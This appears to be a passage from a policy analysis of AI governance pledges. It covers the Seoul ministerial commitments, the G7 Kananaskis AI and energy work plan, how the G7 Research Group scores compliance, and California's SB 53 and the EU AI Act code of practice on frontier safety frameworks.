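The Seoul ministers encouraged companies to consider their environmental footprint but did not ask for figures. A company could therefore say it had done what the ministers asked whether it had halved its electricity use or only discussed the matter at one board meeting.

The major AI companies were evidently still disclosing too little two years later, when António Guterres asked them in Geneva to disclose more. Any gains in efficiency since Seoul would also be weak evidence of the ministers' influence, because electricity is expensive, which gives companies a commercial reason to use chips and models that need less of it.

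The G7 did better with a narrower task. At Kananaskis in June 2025, leaders told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy by the end of the year. Energy and environment ministers agreed one in Toronto on 30 and 31 October, with 21 commitments, according to Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*. Unlike the environmental paragraph that ministers agreed in Seoul, the G7 task had a deadline, a defined product and ministers responsible for electricity.

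One of the leaders' promises was to "adopt AI to help build secure, resilient, and affordable energy systems", which is a different aim from reducing the electricity that AI consumes. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) notes that the summit's documents contained no commitments on clean energy.

### What the compliance scores measure

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has the longest record of checking summit promises. Its volunteers choose a set of priority commitments from each leaders' summit and look for public evidence of what each member did over the following year. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The researchers average the scores and convert them to a percentage:

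percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Average compliance was 80% across the 20 of 148 Kananaskis commitments that were assessed. Two of the 20 were mainly about AI. The first was to sustain programmes that help small businesses adopt it. Six members scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0, so the average was 0.75, or 88%. The second, to use AI in energy systems, also averaged 88%, with Japan and the United Kingdom scoring 0.

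Kirton calculates that G7 members have complied with their AI commitments at an average rate of 92%, compared with 78% for all subjects. The 92% figure is based on four assessments, one each from the summits of 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. Adding one from 2024 and the two from 2025 lowers the average only slightly, to about 91%. But researchers have assessed only seven of roughly 105 AI commitments, and they chose those seven for importance rather than at random.

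The average for digital technology as a whole is lower. Scott, in *G7 France*, puts it at 74% across 22 assessed commitments, but this is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures in the same article. The lowest two are 72% and 75%, and the highest is 100%.

The bigger difficulty is how governments earn points. In 2024 the G7 leaders promised to try to make AI a force for inclusion and equal opportunity in employment. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required at least four strong actions from a government for full marks. Suitable actions included funding research, adding AI to school lessons and setting up retraining programmes. Seven of the eight members got full marks and France got partial marks, for an average of 94%.

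Governments could get credit without showing that opportunities at work had become more equal. The researchers also did not try to separate what governments did because of the promise from what they would have done anyway, and a large rich country will usually have four programmes of this kind under way in any year. "Leading global initiatives and summits on AI and work" also counted as strong action, so a government could get credit for keeping a promise made at one summit by holding another.

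The promises have also shifted away from risks. By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI commitments that G7 leaders made at Charlevoix in 2018 dealt with risks, compared with only eight of nearly 50 at Kananaskis. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, complained that rules for the most advanced models were mostly absent from the Kananaskis discussions. A high score for helping small firms adopt AI doesn't show whether the same governments would keep a promise to restrain a dangerous model.

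These reports also cover only leaders' commitments. They are a useful record of what governments did, and the low scores are informative because the method makes it fairly easy to score well. The lowest score for Kananaskis was 31%, on a commitment to deliver a specific product, a roadmap on markets for critical minerals.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A sceptic can explain most of these results without giving ministers much credit. Governments had commissioned the scientific report before Seoul, leaders had set up the network, and the companies furthest ahead already had safety policies. The ministers' only task of their own with a deadline was to produce proposals on thresholds. That task lapsed without apparent consequences for the 27 countries and the EU, and the next summit focused on other topics.

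On this view, a pledge mostly describes plans that governments and companies already have. That explains the G7's high scores quite well. It explains the companies' behaviour less well, because several published frameworks just as the deadline arrived. It also does not easily explain the survival of the network, which the United States helped to found under one president and kept up under another who had little interest in international AI governance. Officials who have colleagues abroad, a shared document to finish and a meeting scheduled tend to carry on unless told to stop.

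Recent law gives some support to the argument that the meetings create expectations. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and to comply with it. In the EU, companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. Both let companies choose the thresholds, much as the Seoul commitments did.

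The clauses METR quotes from the bill and the code don't mention Seoul, and legislators could have taken the idea directly from Anthropic's 2023 policy. Still, it is easier to require something of a whole industry when a dozen companies are already doing it, and the Seoul deadline is part of the reason they were. The ministers' own statement probably had less influence.

California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken such a commitment.
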